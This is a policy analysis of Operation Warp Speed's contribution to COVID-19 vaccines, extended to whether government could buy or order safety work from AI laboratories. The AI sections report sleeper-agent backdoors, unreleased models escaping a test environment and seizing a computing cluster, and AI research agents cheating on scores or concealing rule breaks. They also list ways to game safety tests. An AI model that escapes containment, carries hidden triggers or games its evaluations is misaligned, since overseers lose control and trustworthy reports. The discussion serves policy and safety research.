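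The program would have been worth its cost even if it accounted for only a small share of the lives saved by vaccines. At the highest spending estimate, $30 billion, and the lowest value per life, $4.5 million, it had to save about 6,700 lives to break even, or one in twenty of the averted deaths that Gupta and colleagues estimated. This test is strict because much of the $30 billion bought doses that the government would have had to buy anyway. The remaining disagreement is therefore about how much the program contributed, which matters to anyone who wants to copy it.

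### The case that the program was decisive

The argument is strongest for Moderna. D'Souza and colleagues doubt that a company of its size could have quickly raised enough money both to run a 30,000-person trial and to build factories to supply a large part of the population. Federal money helped pay for both at once. Moderna's vaccine made up about four in ten of the shots that Americans had received by the end of June 2021. Without it, and if Pfizer could not have made up the difference, the country would have vaccinated at about 60% of its actual pace. The June 2021 simulation included a similar case, in which vaccinating at half the actual pace led to 77,283 more deaths (range 48,499 to 104,519).

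That number is better treated as an upper limit. Moderna raised about $1.3 billion by selling shares in May 2020, more than the $955 million in development money that HHS had promised it by the end of July. It might have paid for its own final trial without that money. But some investors may have bought shares because the government was already backing the company, and Moderna also needed factories, for which the government promised up to $1.5 billion in August.

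Early manufacturing is the other main reason to credit the program. The economists' $390 billion estimate for getting supply three months sooner covers the whole industry, but the government bore most of the financial risk for five of the six developers. At least some of them would have waited longer to build without that support.

The program also insured the country against the failure of mRNA vaccines, which some experts expected. Even with six candidates, modelers in 2020 thought there was about a one-in-four chance that all would fail. Officials would have needed the other four candidates if mRNA had failed, though they look unnecessary now because the two mRNA vaccines did so well. Counting only the doses Americans used leaves out the value of this insurance.

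D'Souza and colleagues also point to the FDA's speed. In one case the agency took two weeks to turn a letter into published guidance, which usually takes a year, and its staff talked to companies more often and less formally than usual. It did this by putting COVID-19 vaccines first, so makers of other drugs waited longer. The FDA would probably have done much the same without Warp Speed, since it had largely stayed out of the program.

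### The case that the vaccines were coming anyway

Pfizer and BioNTech won the first authorization without federal development money. BioNTech began its project in Mainz in mid-January 2020, four months before Trump presented the program. Its public support came from Europe. The European Investment Bank agreed in June to lend it up to €100 million, and the German government granted it up to €375 million in September, after the final trial had begun. Britain ordered 30 million doses two days before the United States placed its first order. Because Pfizer had other customers and BioNTech had other public funders, Pfizer would very likely have finished its trial at about the same time without the American contract.

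The science was also much older than Operation Warp Speed. In 2011 DARPA started a high-risk program called ADEPT, which D'Souza and colleagues credit with critical advances in mRNA vaccines. Such research explains why a vaccine was possible within a year, but not how many doses were ready. Moderna drew on the same discoveries as BioNTech but still had to find money for a large trial and production.

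Companies and institutes in several other countries were also quick. Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before large trials had shown whether it worked. China approved Sinopharm's inactivated vaccine at the end of December, after trials abroad. Warp Speed funded neither vaccine. The dates are not strictly comparable with those in the United States, because the Russian and Chinese regulators accepted less published evidence than the FDA did. Still, they show that developers using different technologies could get vaccines to the public within about a year if their governments made it a high enough priority.

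Dartmouth's *Accelerating Innovation Based on Pandemic Lessons*, a summary of work by D'Souza and colleagues, credits the program with the eleven months from the start of development to the first deliveries. That is too generous, because 126 of the 339 days between the publication of the virus's sequence and the first American shot had passed before the program was announced in the Rose Garden. The claim in D'Souza and colleagues' working paper that the program cut a ten-year timeline to ten months is also too generous, because ten years is the usual time for a vaccine without any of the advantages of 2020. A fairer comparison is with countries that had the same advantages and a different program, or none.

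### Britain and the European Union

Britain, the United States and the European Union all authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine based on the same trial. The coverage figures below are rounded from national vaccination counts.

| | Pfizer-BioNTech authorized | First shots | Population with at least one dose by March 31, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | December 2, 2020 | December 8 | About 46% |
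| United States | December 11, 2020 | December 14 | About 30% |
| European Union | December 21, 2020 | December 26 | About 12% |

The three regulators acted within 19 days of one another, and the American one was not the fastest. This evidence suggests that Warp Speed did little to make the first vaccine available sooner. By spring, the number of people who had been able to get a vaccine differed much more across the three jurisdictions.

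The EU agreed to buy the Pfizer vaccine in November 2020, about four months after Britain and the United States. It received fewer doses in the first months, as one would expect if early orders matter, but ordering late can account for only part of the gap. AstraZeneca, on which the EU had relied heavily, delivered far less than promised, and European factories exported tens of millions of doses while the United States kept nearly all of its own. By the end of 2021, European plants had made far more vaccine than American ones.

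Britain led partly because its health officials delayed second doses until up to twelve weeks after the first, so that more people could have one dose. At the end of March about 7% of Britons had received both doses, compared with about 16% of Americans.

Britain also had a program. Its government set up a Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020, and the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, who ran it, bought early from developers using several technologies. The comparison is therefore better evidence for early public buying in general than for the American version, which also involved generals and priority ratings.

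The effect of Warp Speed's trial funding is easier to isolate for AstraZeneca's vaccine. British regulators authorized it on December 30, 2020, using trials in Britain, Brazil and South Africa, while the large American trial that Warp Speed had supported was still under way. The American trial produced better evidence about the vaccine, but its results came months after people in Britain began receiving it.

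### Treatments and tests

D'Souza and colleagues also compare the vaccines with the American work on treatments and tests, which went less smoothly. They describe this work as outside the program in their draft's summary but later call it the program's "secondary arms." Officials used a different mix of tools for treatments and tests than for vaccines.

The National Institutes of Health ran the testing effort, RADx, with $1.5 billion, all of it push funding. Its reviewers held week-long selection rounds modeled on a television show in which investors question entrepreneurs, then gave the winners a month to validate their tests before paying for clinical studies and manufacturing. Companies RADx backed received 32 emergency authorizations and put more than 840 million tests on the market in late 2020 and 2021.

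Home tests that detect several viruses at once reached Americans later than people in Europe and Australia, and D'Souza and colleagues blame the regulators. Before the pandemic, the FDA had approved one home test for an infection, an HIV test in 2012. It judged new tests by the harm a wrong result could do to the user and gave no weight to the benefit of finding infectious people early. The test maker Lucira filed for bankruptcy on the day the FDA authorized its combined flu and COVID-19 test, and cited the long review as one cause.

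Testing is the more useful of the two comparisons because the technology already worked, as Azar said it did for vaccines. Testing lacked a settled standard and a large order placed in advance, which fits the view that those two things mattered for vaccines. But RADx had $1.5 billion, much less than Warp Speed's $18 billion, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the method. The United States had also fallen behind on testing before RADx existed. The CDC had sent out faulty test kits, and by March 17, 2020, the country had tested 125 people per million, while South Korea had tested more than 5,000 per million.

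For treatments, officials mostly looked for drugs that the FDA had already approved or that were already in trials for other diseases, because they wanted treatments by the end of 2020. The National Institutes of Health wrote six master protocols, shared trial plans under which researchers could test several drugs at once. By November 2020 four treatments had received emergency authorization: remdesivir, plasma from recovered patients, an antibody from Eli Lilly and hydroxychloroquine. This list overstates the program's achievement, since the FDA had authorized remdesivir and hydroxychloroquine before the program's launch and soon revoked its authorization of hydroxychloroquine.

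The program did use its vaccine methods for antibodies. It paid Regeneron $450 million for between 70,000 and 300,000 doses before the trials had ended, or $1,500 to $6,400 a dose. But the price and the usual need for an infusion made the drug hard to give to many people. Pfizer's antiviral pill Paxlovid, which patients could take at home, was not authorized until December 2021. Treatments were also scientifically harder than vaccines because researchers were still finding out which drugs worked. Their slower progress is therefore weak evidence about whether Warp Speed was well designed, though it supports Azar's warning that such a program cannot schedule discoveries.

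### Which months the program saved

Moderna's timeline is the best place to look for an effect, because it received the most help.

| Stage | Dates | Days | Likely effect of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus sequence to first volunteer | January 10 to March 16, 2020 | 66 | None, since it did not yet exist |
| First volunteer to final trial | March 16 to July 27, 2020 | 133 | Some, through money, trial sites and overlapping phases |
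| Final trial to authorization | July 27 to December 18, 2020 | 144 | Little, since the trial had to wait for infections and two months of follow-up |
| Authorization to 360 million Pfizer and Moderna doses | December 18, 2020, to the end of June 2021 | 194 | Probably the largest, through factories built during the trials |

Pfizer reached authorization a week faster than Moderna without the program's trial network or development money. Federal help probably allowed Moderna, which had never run a large trial, to keep up with a more experienced company, and so gave the country a second very good vaccine that winter.

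In the last stage, the program most clearly paid for work that the companies would otherwise have put off. It also helped them with visas, customs and materials. Without Warp Speed, Americans would probably still have received their first shots in December 2020, but there would have been fewer doses through the winter and spring, when thousands of people were dying each day. If the half-pace simulation is a guide, the program itself could have saved tens of thousands of lives, well below the 140,000 often credited to it. That is an inference from a model of slower vaccination, and it would be too low if, without the program, Moderna had failed and Pfizer's factories had run into trouble at the same time.

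### What the government did with the model

HHS tried to keep some of the program's powers. It had relied on the Defense Department to carry out $90 billion in contracts between 2020 and 2023, and it asked Congress for similar contracting flexibility of its own.

The Biden administration's successor program, Project NextGen, began in April 2023 with $5 billion for longer-lasting COVID-19 vaccines and better treatments. BARDA and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases ran it mainly through ordinary research awards, without the promises to buy that were central in 2020, though the program set aside $100 million for prize competitions on vaccine patches. D'Souza and colleagues thought its aims were too broad for its resources.

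The second Trump administration then turned against mRNA vaccines, which had made the first administration's program famous. In May 2025 HHS canceled a contract worth nearly $600 million for Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. HHS (2025) announced on August 5 that it was winding down mRNA vaccine development at BARDA. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) lists the effects on 22 projects. HHS ended contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, cut the mRNA work out of others, and rejected proposals from Pfizer and Sanofi. ABC News' *RFK Jr. cancels at least $500M in mRNA vaccine funding* (2025) reported that some late-stage contracts could be completed but that HHS would start no new mRNA projects.

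Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that the vaccines do not protect well against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Protection against infection did fade as variants spread, but the vaccines' main value was in preventing severe illness, and Moderna's prevented nearly all of it in the trial. Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist, warned in AJMC, a health-care journal, that companies might no longer be able to rely on the federal government to drive medical innovation.

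That warning applies to Warp Speed's contracts, because a company that builds a factory after the government promises to buy its product has to trust the next health secretary to keep that promise. In 2025 HHS canceled development work but did not refuse to pay for finished doses, so it did not break exactly this kind of promise. A cautious company would still ask for more money up front next time.

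The cuts were not limited to mRNA vaccines. On the same day in August, BARDA partly terminated a Project NextGen trial of a COVID-19 vaccine pill, roughly halving the number of participants. Vaxart (2026), the developer, reports that about $345 million in funding is now available, $116 million less than before. BARDA pays the company through ATI, the intermediary that the Army used in 2020. Vaxart expects the main results in the first half of 2027.

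Even approved vaccines are now less certain to reach patients. Kennedy replaced the committee that advised the CDC on who should get which vaccine, and in March 2026 a federal judge stopped the new committee from meeting. The FDA has since approved a new flu vaccine, mFlusiva, but the CDC has not recommended it to anyone, according to AP's *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*. Private insurers have so far followed the advice of medical societies.

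BARDA still uses pull funding on a small scale. ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) describes a competition for drugs that work against whole families of viruses, such as the one that includes dengue and Zika. In August 2026 BARDA raised the total prize money from $100 million to $150 million, which is less than 1% of Warp Speed's budget. The nine winners so far each received $2.5 million for a promising approach, so this part of the prize works more like a research grant, but later rounds pay for reaching milestones.

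The Operation Warp Speed name may next be applied to cancer vaccines, though perhaps without the same method. In October 2026 Anthony Letai, the director of the National Cancer Institute, described plans for a partnership of government, companies and charities, and an organizer said she hoped it would resemble the collaboration behind the COVID-19 shots, according to Asianet Newsable's *BNTX, NVAX, MRNA Lead Vaccine Rally*, which cites the New York Times. Most of these vaccines use mRNA. They treat people who already have cancer, and manufacturers make each one for a single patient, so the government could not order 100 million identical doses in advance. The partnership is due to start in December, and the organizer wants patients to be able to get a vaccine in a doctor's office within seven to ten years.

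## Buying safety work from AI laboratories

Safety work at AI laboratories is even harder to order in advance than personalized cancer vaccines, because nobody has agreed on how to define a unit of it. An official who wanted to use the vaccine program's methods could still follow its steps, starting by asking whether the emergency suits those methods.

### Whether the emergency fits

AI meets some of D'Souza and colleagues' five conditions for a crash program better than others. Whether it meets the condition of national importance depends on how much weight one gives to warnings. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support the tools needed to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The Institute for Progress examined that request in August and described three dangers. New abilities in fields such as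 virology could arrive before defenses against them, companies could lose control of their models, and one company could gain too much power. The institute found these dangers plausible but hard to evaluate on existing evidence. Economists could estimate the pandemic's daily cost because people were already dying, but nobody can do the same for an AI disaster that has not happened.

The urgency comes from the possibility that AI will soon automate AI research. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that this could fully happen by 2028, and METR, an organization that tests AI systems, projected in a simple forecast that AI would do over 99% of the tasks by 2032. In a prospectus filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that using AI to speed up its research may make its models advance faster than its safety work, according to *Anthropic IPO filing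 to put AI investment boom to the test*. But the Institute for Progress notes that the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speedup in capabilities as of August. An official who expects full automation by 2028 should fund several safety approaches at once, while one who expects it much later could save money by trying them in turn.

The need for coordination is clearer. The Institute for Progress argues in its proposal for an AI security program that skilled people are spread too thinly for each laboratory to build its own security tools. Companies also hesitate to slow their research alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, but will slow its research only if the whole industry does.

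Companies do some safety work without government help. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, expects them to fix failures that customers notice, such as a chatbot giving bad service. He expects them to neglect costly research into why models behave unexpectedly, defenses against foreign governments, and accidents in which many AI agents interact and nobody is clearly liable. But Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. A government could therefore easily pay for precautions that a company would have taken anyway.

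AI safety as a whole does not meet the condition of having a definable goal. The Institute for Progress says that researchers do not even agree on which directions are most likely to make AI systems secure and reliable. Azar objected that a Warp Speed for Alzheimer's disease would need discovery before execution, and the same objection applies to AI safety. Research on some parts of the problem is further along, and a purchase program would have to start with those.

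### What the "dose" would be

Four kinds of safety work come closest to something that the government could describe in a contract.

| What the government could buy | How to verify it | How a laboratory could game it |
|---|---|---|
| A security standard met | Hired attackers try to steal a model, and testers see whether a model can break out | Prepare one site for inspection and keep valuable work elsewhere |
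| Independent tests passed | An outside body runs tests that the laboratory has never seen | Train on lookalike questions, or submit many versions and keep the luckiest score |
| A tool that detects tampering | The buyer plants faults in some models and counts how many the tool finds | Flag every model, or learn how the buyer plants faults |
| Computing hours spent on safety work | Evaluators inside the company check usage records | Relabel other research, or cut existing safety work before the contract starts |

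Buying security looks most like ordinary procurement, but officials would first need a standard. The Institute for Progress recommends that defense and intelligence agencies develop guidelines for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and test those guidelines in a government facility. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, would take part. Laboratories have resisted stricter security requirements, often because the necessary tools do not exist.

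Inspectors would also need to test whether a model can get out, because a standard against theft would only cover whether an intruder can get in. In July 2026 OpenAI's unreleased models broke out of an isolated test environment and took over one of the company's computing clusters before attacking outside services. Inspections would have to be unannounced. Emergent's staff removed warning tags from vaccine containers an hour before an FDA tour, and a laboratory could just as easily hide problems before a scheduled visit.

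Detection tools suit a promise to buy fairly well, because the buyer can test them. The Institute for Progress is most worried about "sleeper agents", AI systems that someone has tampered with so that a phrase or event triggers harmful behavior. Researchers showed in 2024 that they could deliberately train such a model and that standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A buyer can therefore make sleeper agents and check whether a tool finds them.

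Suppose officials tamper with 10 of 20 models. A tool that flags all 20 would catch every tampered model but be useless, so the contract must also limit false alarms. It might require the tool to flag at least 9 of the 10 tampered models and at most 1 of the other 10. A tool that decided by coin toss would pass about once in 8,700 attempts. Passing would still show only that the tool catches the kinds of tampering that officials thought of.

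The Institute for Progress said there was no known way to detect these agents, so a company would be betting on a discovery. Pull funding would let officials avoid choosing among theories, but only a very large reward would attract a company with a small chance of success.

Computing hours are the easiest unit to count. OpenAI already tracks its researchers' use of coding agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. But records like these show who used the chips without showing the purpose. A laboratory that trains a model to write code with fewer security holes could fairly call the work either safety research or product development.

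An official would also need to know how much safety work the laboratory was already doing. Anthropic treats its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how much goes to training, research and customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The government could measure usage for some months before signing, but a laboratory that expected a contract could delay safety work until the government was paying for it.

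One remedy is for the government to pay a laboratory to let university and nonprofit researchers run experiments on its models. The laboratory could not then relabel its own projects, and outsiders would see the results. The laboratory could still give the researchers an older model or a slow connection, so the contract would have to specify the model and the quality of access.

### Ten failures that researchers can now measure

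Independent tests are the most developed of the four. The best recent evidence on them comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic, its fellowship program and the University of California, Berkeley. They chose ten ways a model can misbehave, including deception, flattery, revealing private information and obeying disguised harmful requests, and had AI agents look for training methods that reduce each one.

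Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agent kept trying for up to 48 hours.

The scoring has features that a government buyer could copy. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

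share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% on a test has closed half the gap to 100%. They then combined the shares from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%. A method that does nothing for one of the tests scores zero, which discourages perfecting one easy test and neglecting the others.

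The agents never saw the test questions and did not know that one more test existed. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Without that check, a contractor could pass many safety tests with a model that refuses every request.

The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The gains also held when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. When the agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. A government that paid for results on a single published benchmark would therefore probably get a model that did well on that benchmark but not on other tests.

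Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had addressed, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents because people had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' best method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised its score.

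Chen and colleagues caught and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the test, or concealed that they had broken a rule. A human contractor paid by the score would be tempted to do the same. The researchers used a second AI model to read each agent's code before training, and a government would need to inspect a laboratory's methods at least that closely.

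The target models in the main experiments were tiny by commercial standards, though the agents also reduced all ten failures together in two larger models. The researchers chose these failures because public tests for them already existed. They contrast these failures with problems such as supervising a model whose work people cannot judge, where an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed.

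The low cost of this kind of work is another reason for caution about buying it. An agent costs roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960 per failure, plus the chips for training. A laboratory hardly needs a federal contract to pay for that, and its customers already want models that do not lie or leak private data. Companies have their own reasons to do most of the safety work that is easiest to specify, while most of Kraprayoon's neglected problems are harder to write into a contract. Tampering detectors and outside access to models may be the best things to buy, because officials can check them and companies have weaker reasons to provide them.

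### Six proposals with different aims

Samuel Hammond's plan is the oldest and most forceful. His *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) proposed that the government compel the leading companies to work together on safety research. Companies could continue low-risk work freely. They would have to disclose plans for somewhat more powerful models and accept outside audits, and could run the riskiest training only in government data centers cut off from other networks. Hammond wanted the government to spend several billion dollars building models more powerful than companies could justify commercially, so that researchers could study the dangers years in advance.

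AI development costs have risen since then. Hammond cited an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic alone spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Several billion dollars would no longer put a government project ahead of the companies.

The Institute for Progress has proposed a $250 million AI security pilot focused on sleeper agents. The Commerce and Defense departments would jointly set up an AI Security Office with fewer than 200 staff. One group would attack laboratories' data and training methods while another tested defenses, and about 80% of the money would go to outside organizations, partly through other transaction agreements. The pilot would be judged by the quality of its analyses and exercises and by how well the simulated attacks worked.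 Those measures are reasonable for an exploratory project, but an official could not use them to decide when to pay a company for a finished product.

The institute's August 2026 plan comes closest to buying a change in what laboratories do. The government would decide which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a laboratory crossed one, incentives would encourage it to move staff and computing to making further automation safer or to getting existing AI to more people. Only the first is safety work, and the plan leaves open whether the government should try to influence where the resources go. Its modest first steps include philanthropic prizes for tools that let outsiders check what a data center is running, and at least $84 million a year for CAISI. Fist and colleagues, who wrote a shorter version, add that no measure should put more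 cautious laboratories at a disadvantage, which a poorly designed purchase could easily do.

Kraprayoon does not mention Warp Speed by name in his memo, but he borrows its most distinctive tool, the promise to buy. He would use one form of it, advance market commitments, for technologies with clear milestones, such as secure computing environments for training large models, and quick grants for more basic research. Companies that supplied models and computing to a joint consortium would keep the commercial rights to the results. Agencies could start by moving 5% to 10% of their existing AI research money. A fellowship for researchers and grant managers would cost about $40 million a year.

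Sebastien Laye, the economist who called for a Warp Speed for AI in the Washington Examiner, wanted almost the opposite of what the letter's signers want. He wanted the country to build an AI researcher that could make ten years of progress in one, and he was certain it could do so within a year with enough coordination. Under his plan, the government would define benchmarks, fund ambitious projects, organize computing and protect laboratories from foreign spies. This would speed up the automation that worries the employees.

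Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, writing in Townhall in November 2026, asked the president to get laboratories to commit at least 75% of their computing to serving businesses, researchers and the public. Under his proposal, evaluators the companies had already agreed to admit would check compliance. He wants to turn companies away from AI that builds its own successors and toward curing disease. But serving more customers does not itself make a model safer, and it could spread the effects of a flaw more widely.

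| Proposal | Main aim | Size | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond, 2023 | Safety, partly by building more powerful models | Several billion dollars | Compelled cooperation and government data centers |
| Kraprayoon, 2025 | Security and reliability | 5–10% of agencies' AI research money to start | Purchase promises, prizes, grants and a consortium |
| Laye, July 2025 | Speed and security | No figure | Benchmarks, funding and coordinated computing |
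| Institute for Progress, pilot | Security | $250 million | Simulated attacks and outside contracts |
| Institute for Progress, August 2026 | Safety and wider use of AI | At least $84 million a year for CAISI | Thresholds, then incentives to move resources |
| Thayer, November 2026 | Public use of AI | 75% of each company's computing | A voluntary commitment that evaluators check |

Thayer's proposal would affect companies far more than the others, though it would cost the government nothing. Anthropic's total computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, of which serving paying and free users took at most $3.02 billion, or 34%. If that share had been 75%, the amount left for training, research and internal use would have fallen from at least $5.93 billion to $2.24 billion, a cut of more than 60%.

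### The price of a tenth of one laboratory's research

Suppose the government wanted to buy 10% of one laboratory's research computing for a year and have the company use it for safety work. Anthropic is the easiest laboratory to price because its prospectus disclosed its finances. The example below uses simple assumptions and is not a forecast.

Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That ratio fell in the third quarter, when revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), so the computing bill for the quarter must have been more than $8.1 billion. If training, research and internal use took 66% of that, as in the first half of the year, they cost at least $5.4 billion in the quarter, or about $21.5 billion over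 a year. Buying a tenth of that computing for safety work would cost about $2.2 billion a year, before any compensation to the company for falling behind.

The price could soon be higher. Anthropic had about $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within the next 12 months, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If two-thirds of that went to research, a tenth of the research share would cost about $4.7 billion.

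Compensation depends on how much a slower year of research would reduce sales. If a laboratory with 10% less research computing makes 10% less progress, it will be 1.2 months behind after a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was growing by about $10 billion a month in October, so a 1.2-month delay would leave it with about $12 billion less annualized revenue at the end of the year. Because the gap would grow gradually from zero over the year, the average shortfall would be half that, and the company would lose about $6 billion of sales. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers, partner fees and marketing, so the lost profit would be about $4.0 billion.

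If the laboratory never catches up, it stays $12 billion a year short through the following year and loses another $7.9 billion of profit.

| | Illustrative cost | Share of Warp Speed's $18 billion | Share of Anthropic's $81 billion annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing only | $2.2 billion | 12% | 3% |
| Computing and lost profit for one year | $6.2 billion | 34% | 8% |
| Computing and lost profit for two years | $14.1 billion | 78% | 17% |

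The middle figure is close to the $6.0 billion that the government had committed to Pfizer by March 2021. The compensation is the weakest part of the calculation, because research computing is only one influence on progress, and sales also depend on marketing and on how much computing the company has for customers. Annualized revenue grew by closer to $7 billion a month between the second and third quarters, and using that rate would lower the first year's lost profit to about $2.9 billion. The loss could also be larger, because customers may switch to a rival altogether once its model is clearly better. If investors thought the delay had reduced Anthropic's value by 1% from the $1.5 trillion implied by its share sale, shareholders would lose $15 billion.

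The company might instead rent extra chips and keep its own research going. Anthropic pays more per unit for computing at short notice, and at an illustrative premium of 50%, the replacement computing would cost about $3.3 billion. The government would then get more safety work without slowing anything else. An official who also wanted to reduce risky research would have to forbid the company from renting replacements and pay the higher price.

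Buying from several laboratories at once could remove much of the need for compensation. Three companies of Anthropic's size would charge about $6.6 billion for the computing alone, and none would fall behind the other two. This is slightly more than the $6.2 billion for one company with a year's compensation, but it would buy three times as much safety work. The approach works only if the main rivals join, including any abroad that customers could turn to, and if the companies can lawfully coordinate the change.

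### Objections to a purchase

Critics can fairly say that safety work has no equivalent of the FDA to judge it. CAISI comes closest, but the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress wants for it is less than Anthropic's average daily computing bill in the third quarter. A small office would be judging companies that know far more about their own models, and a narrow test could give people false confidence in a system that fails in ways the test doesn't cover.

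Officials do not need a general test of safety to buy specific safety work. They can plant faults and see whether a tool finds them, or confirm that outside researchers got the access the government paid for. This approach works for small contracts, but it does little to address the larger worry that a model might pass every available test and still pursue goals its makers did not intend, because nobody can yet write a test that would detect this.

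Money for safety may also speed up the technology it is meant to restrain. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents running a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 5, finished training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, they brought it close to the released model's scores on the ten failures. If that holds up more widely, a company could prepare a new product faster. Agents that can search for safer training methods can presumably search for more capable models too. A grant for computing can also replace money that the laboratory would have spent on safety, leaving it free to spend that money on something else.

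People who support paying laboratories answer this in different ways. The Institute for Progress accepts faster progress if the safety work comes first, since its plan is meant to let automated research continue with less danger. Hammond accepted even the risk of building a dangerous system, because he preferred to discover the problem under controlled conditions. Neither answer will satisfy someone who thinks capabilities are already advancing too fast. For them, security and checking tools would be better purchases, because these contribute less directly to stronger models than general training methods do.

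The laboratories' wealth is the objection that has grown most since these proposals began. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, then raised $81.3 billion in a share sale. A $2.2 billion contract would equal less than 2% of those holdings, before counting the share sale. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, so it needs rapid growth. By Mowshowitz's reading, it told investors that it would lose to rivals if it did not automate its research. It therefore has little reason to accept a payment that covers only its costs.

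On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said (News, *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut*, 2026). If he keeps that promise, a government would sometimes be paying for a delay that would have happened anyway. The founders could also accept a contract that investors disliked, because a single share gives them 50.1% of the votes.

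Pfizer was also rich, but it still came to need federal help getting materials. AI laboratories may likewise value things that money cannot quickly buy more than money itself. Kraprayoon suggests offering them security tools that would let them enter regulated industries, and government-funded researchers to work on their problems. Electricity and permission to build data centers would probably appeal to them more. The Institute for Progress already wants the government to make both easier to get, and officials could make that help conditional on safety work. But more data centers would also let the laboratories build more powerful models sooner.

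Federal money could matter much more to nonprofit research groups and small companies, as it did to Moderna. The Institute for Progress describes the nonprofits as too small and poorly funded to solve the sleeper-agent problem. A contract worth 1% of Anthropic's cash would transform most of them. They could build detectors and test models, but they would still need a laboratory's permission to study its newest systems.

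## Ordering or coordinating a change of work at AI laboratories

An AI laboratory with more than $130 billion in cash can easily turn down a federal contract, but it may find a federal order harder to refuse. The Defense Production Act gives the president two powers that might change what a laboratory does when money would not. Priority ratings put the government's orders ahead of other customers'. Voluntary agreements let competing companies cooperate under a plan and give them a defense against antitrust suits over that cooperation. Congress designed both powers mainly to deal with factories and shortages.

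### What a rated order could get

Computing capacity is the easiest resource for officials to order. Cloud companies already rent chips by the hour, so an order for a stated number of chips from a stated date can qualify for a priority rating. If the government wanted to test a new model and every suitable chip was in use, a rated order would require the cloud company to serve the testers first.

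Suppose a cloud company is renting 60,000 chips to a laboratory for a 60-day training run. A federal testing office places a rated order for 6,000 chips for 30 days, and the cloud company takes all of them from that run. The laboratory loses 6,000 × 30, or 180,000, of the 3.6 million chip-days it planned to use. It needs three more days with all 60,000 chips to make up for this, so the run finishes 5% late.

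A rating is much less useful for slowing a laboratory down. Officials would have to pay as much for the chips they took as they would in a voluntary purchase, and the company could still rent replacements elsewhere.

The Defense Production Act cannot quickly add capacity either. In October 2026 the Trump administration invoked the act's funding powers to spend $150 million on raising gasoline and diesel output. Tom Kloza, an adviser to Gulf Oil, said in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* that refineries had no spare capacity, so "production can't be added regardless of political will." Data centers also take a long time to build.

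Whether a company could refuse an order depends mostly on whether it already sells the thing.

| What officials might order | Could the company refuse? |
|---|---|
| Chips from a cloud company | Probably not, since it already rents them out |
| Tests from a company that sells testing | Probably not |
| Use of a model that the laboratory sells | Probably not, if the government accepts the usual terms |
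| Access to an unreleased model | Probably, because the laboratory does not sell it |
| A tampering detector that nobody has invented | Yes, because no company supplies one |
| Researchers moved to safety work | Yes, because the act does not reach employment contracts |

Unreleased models are a serious gap in what rated orders cover. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 were not yet on sale, so a rated order would probably not have let outside testers examine them beforehand.

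Officials might try to get around the rule on employment by ordering a finished piece of safety research and leaving the laboratory to assign the staff. The laboratory could reply that it doesn't sell such research.

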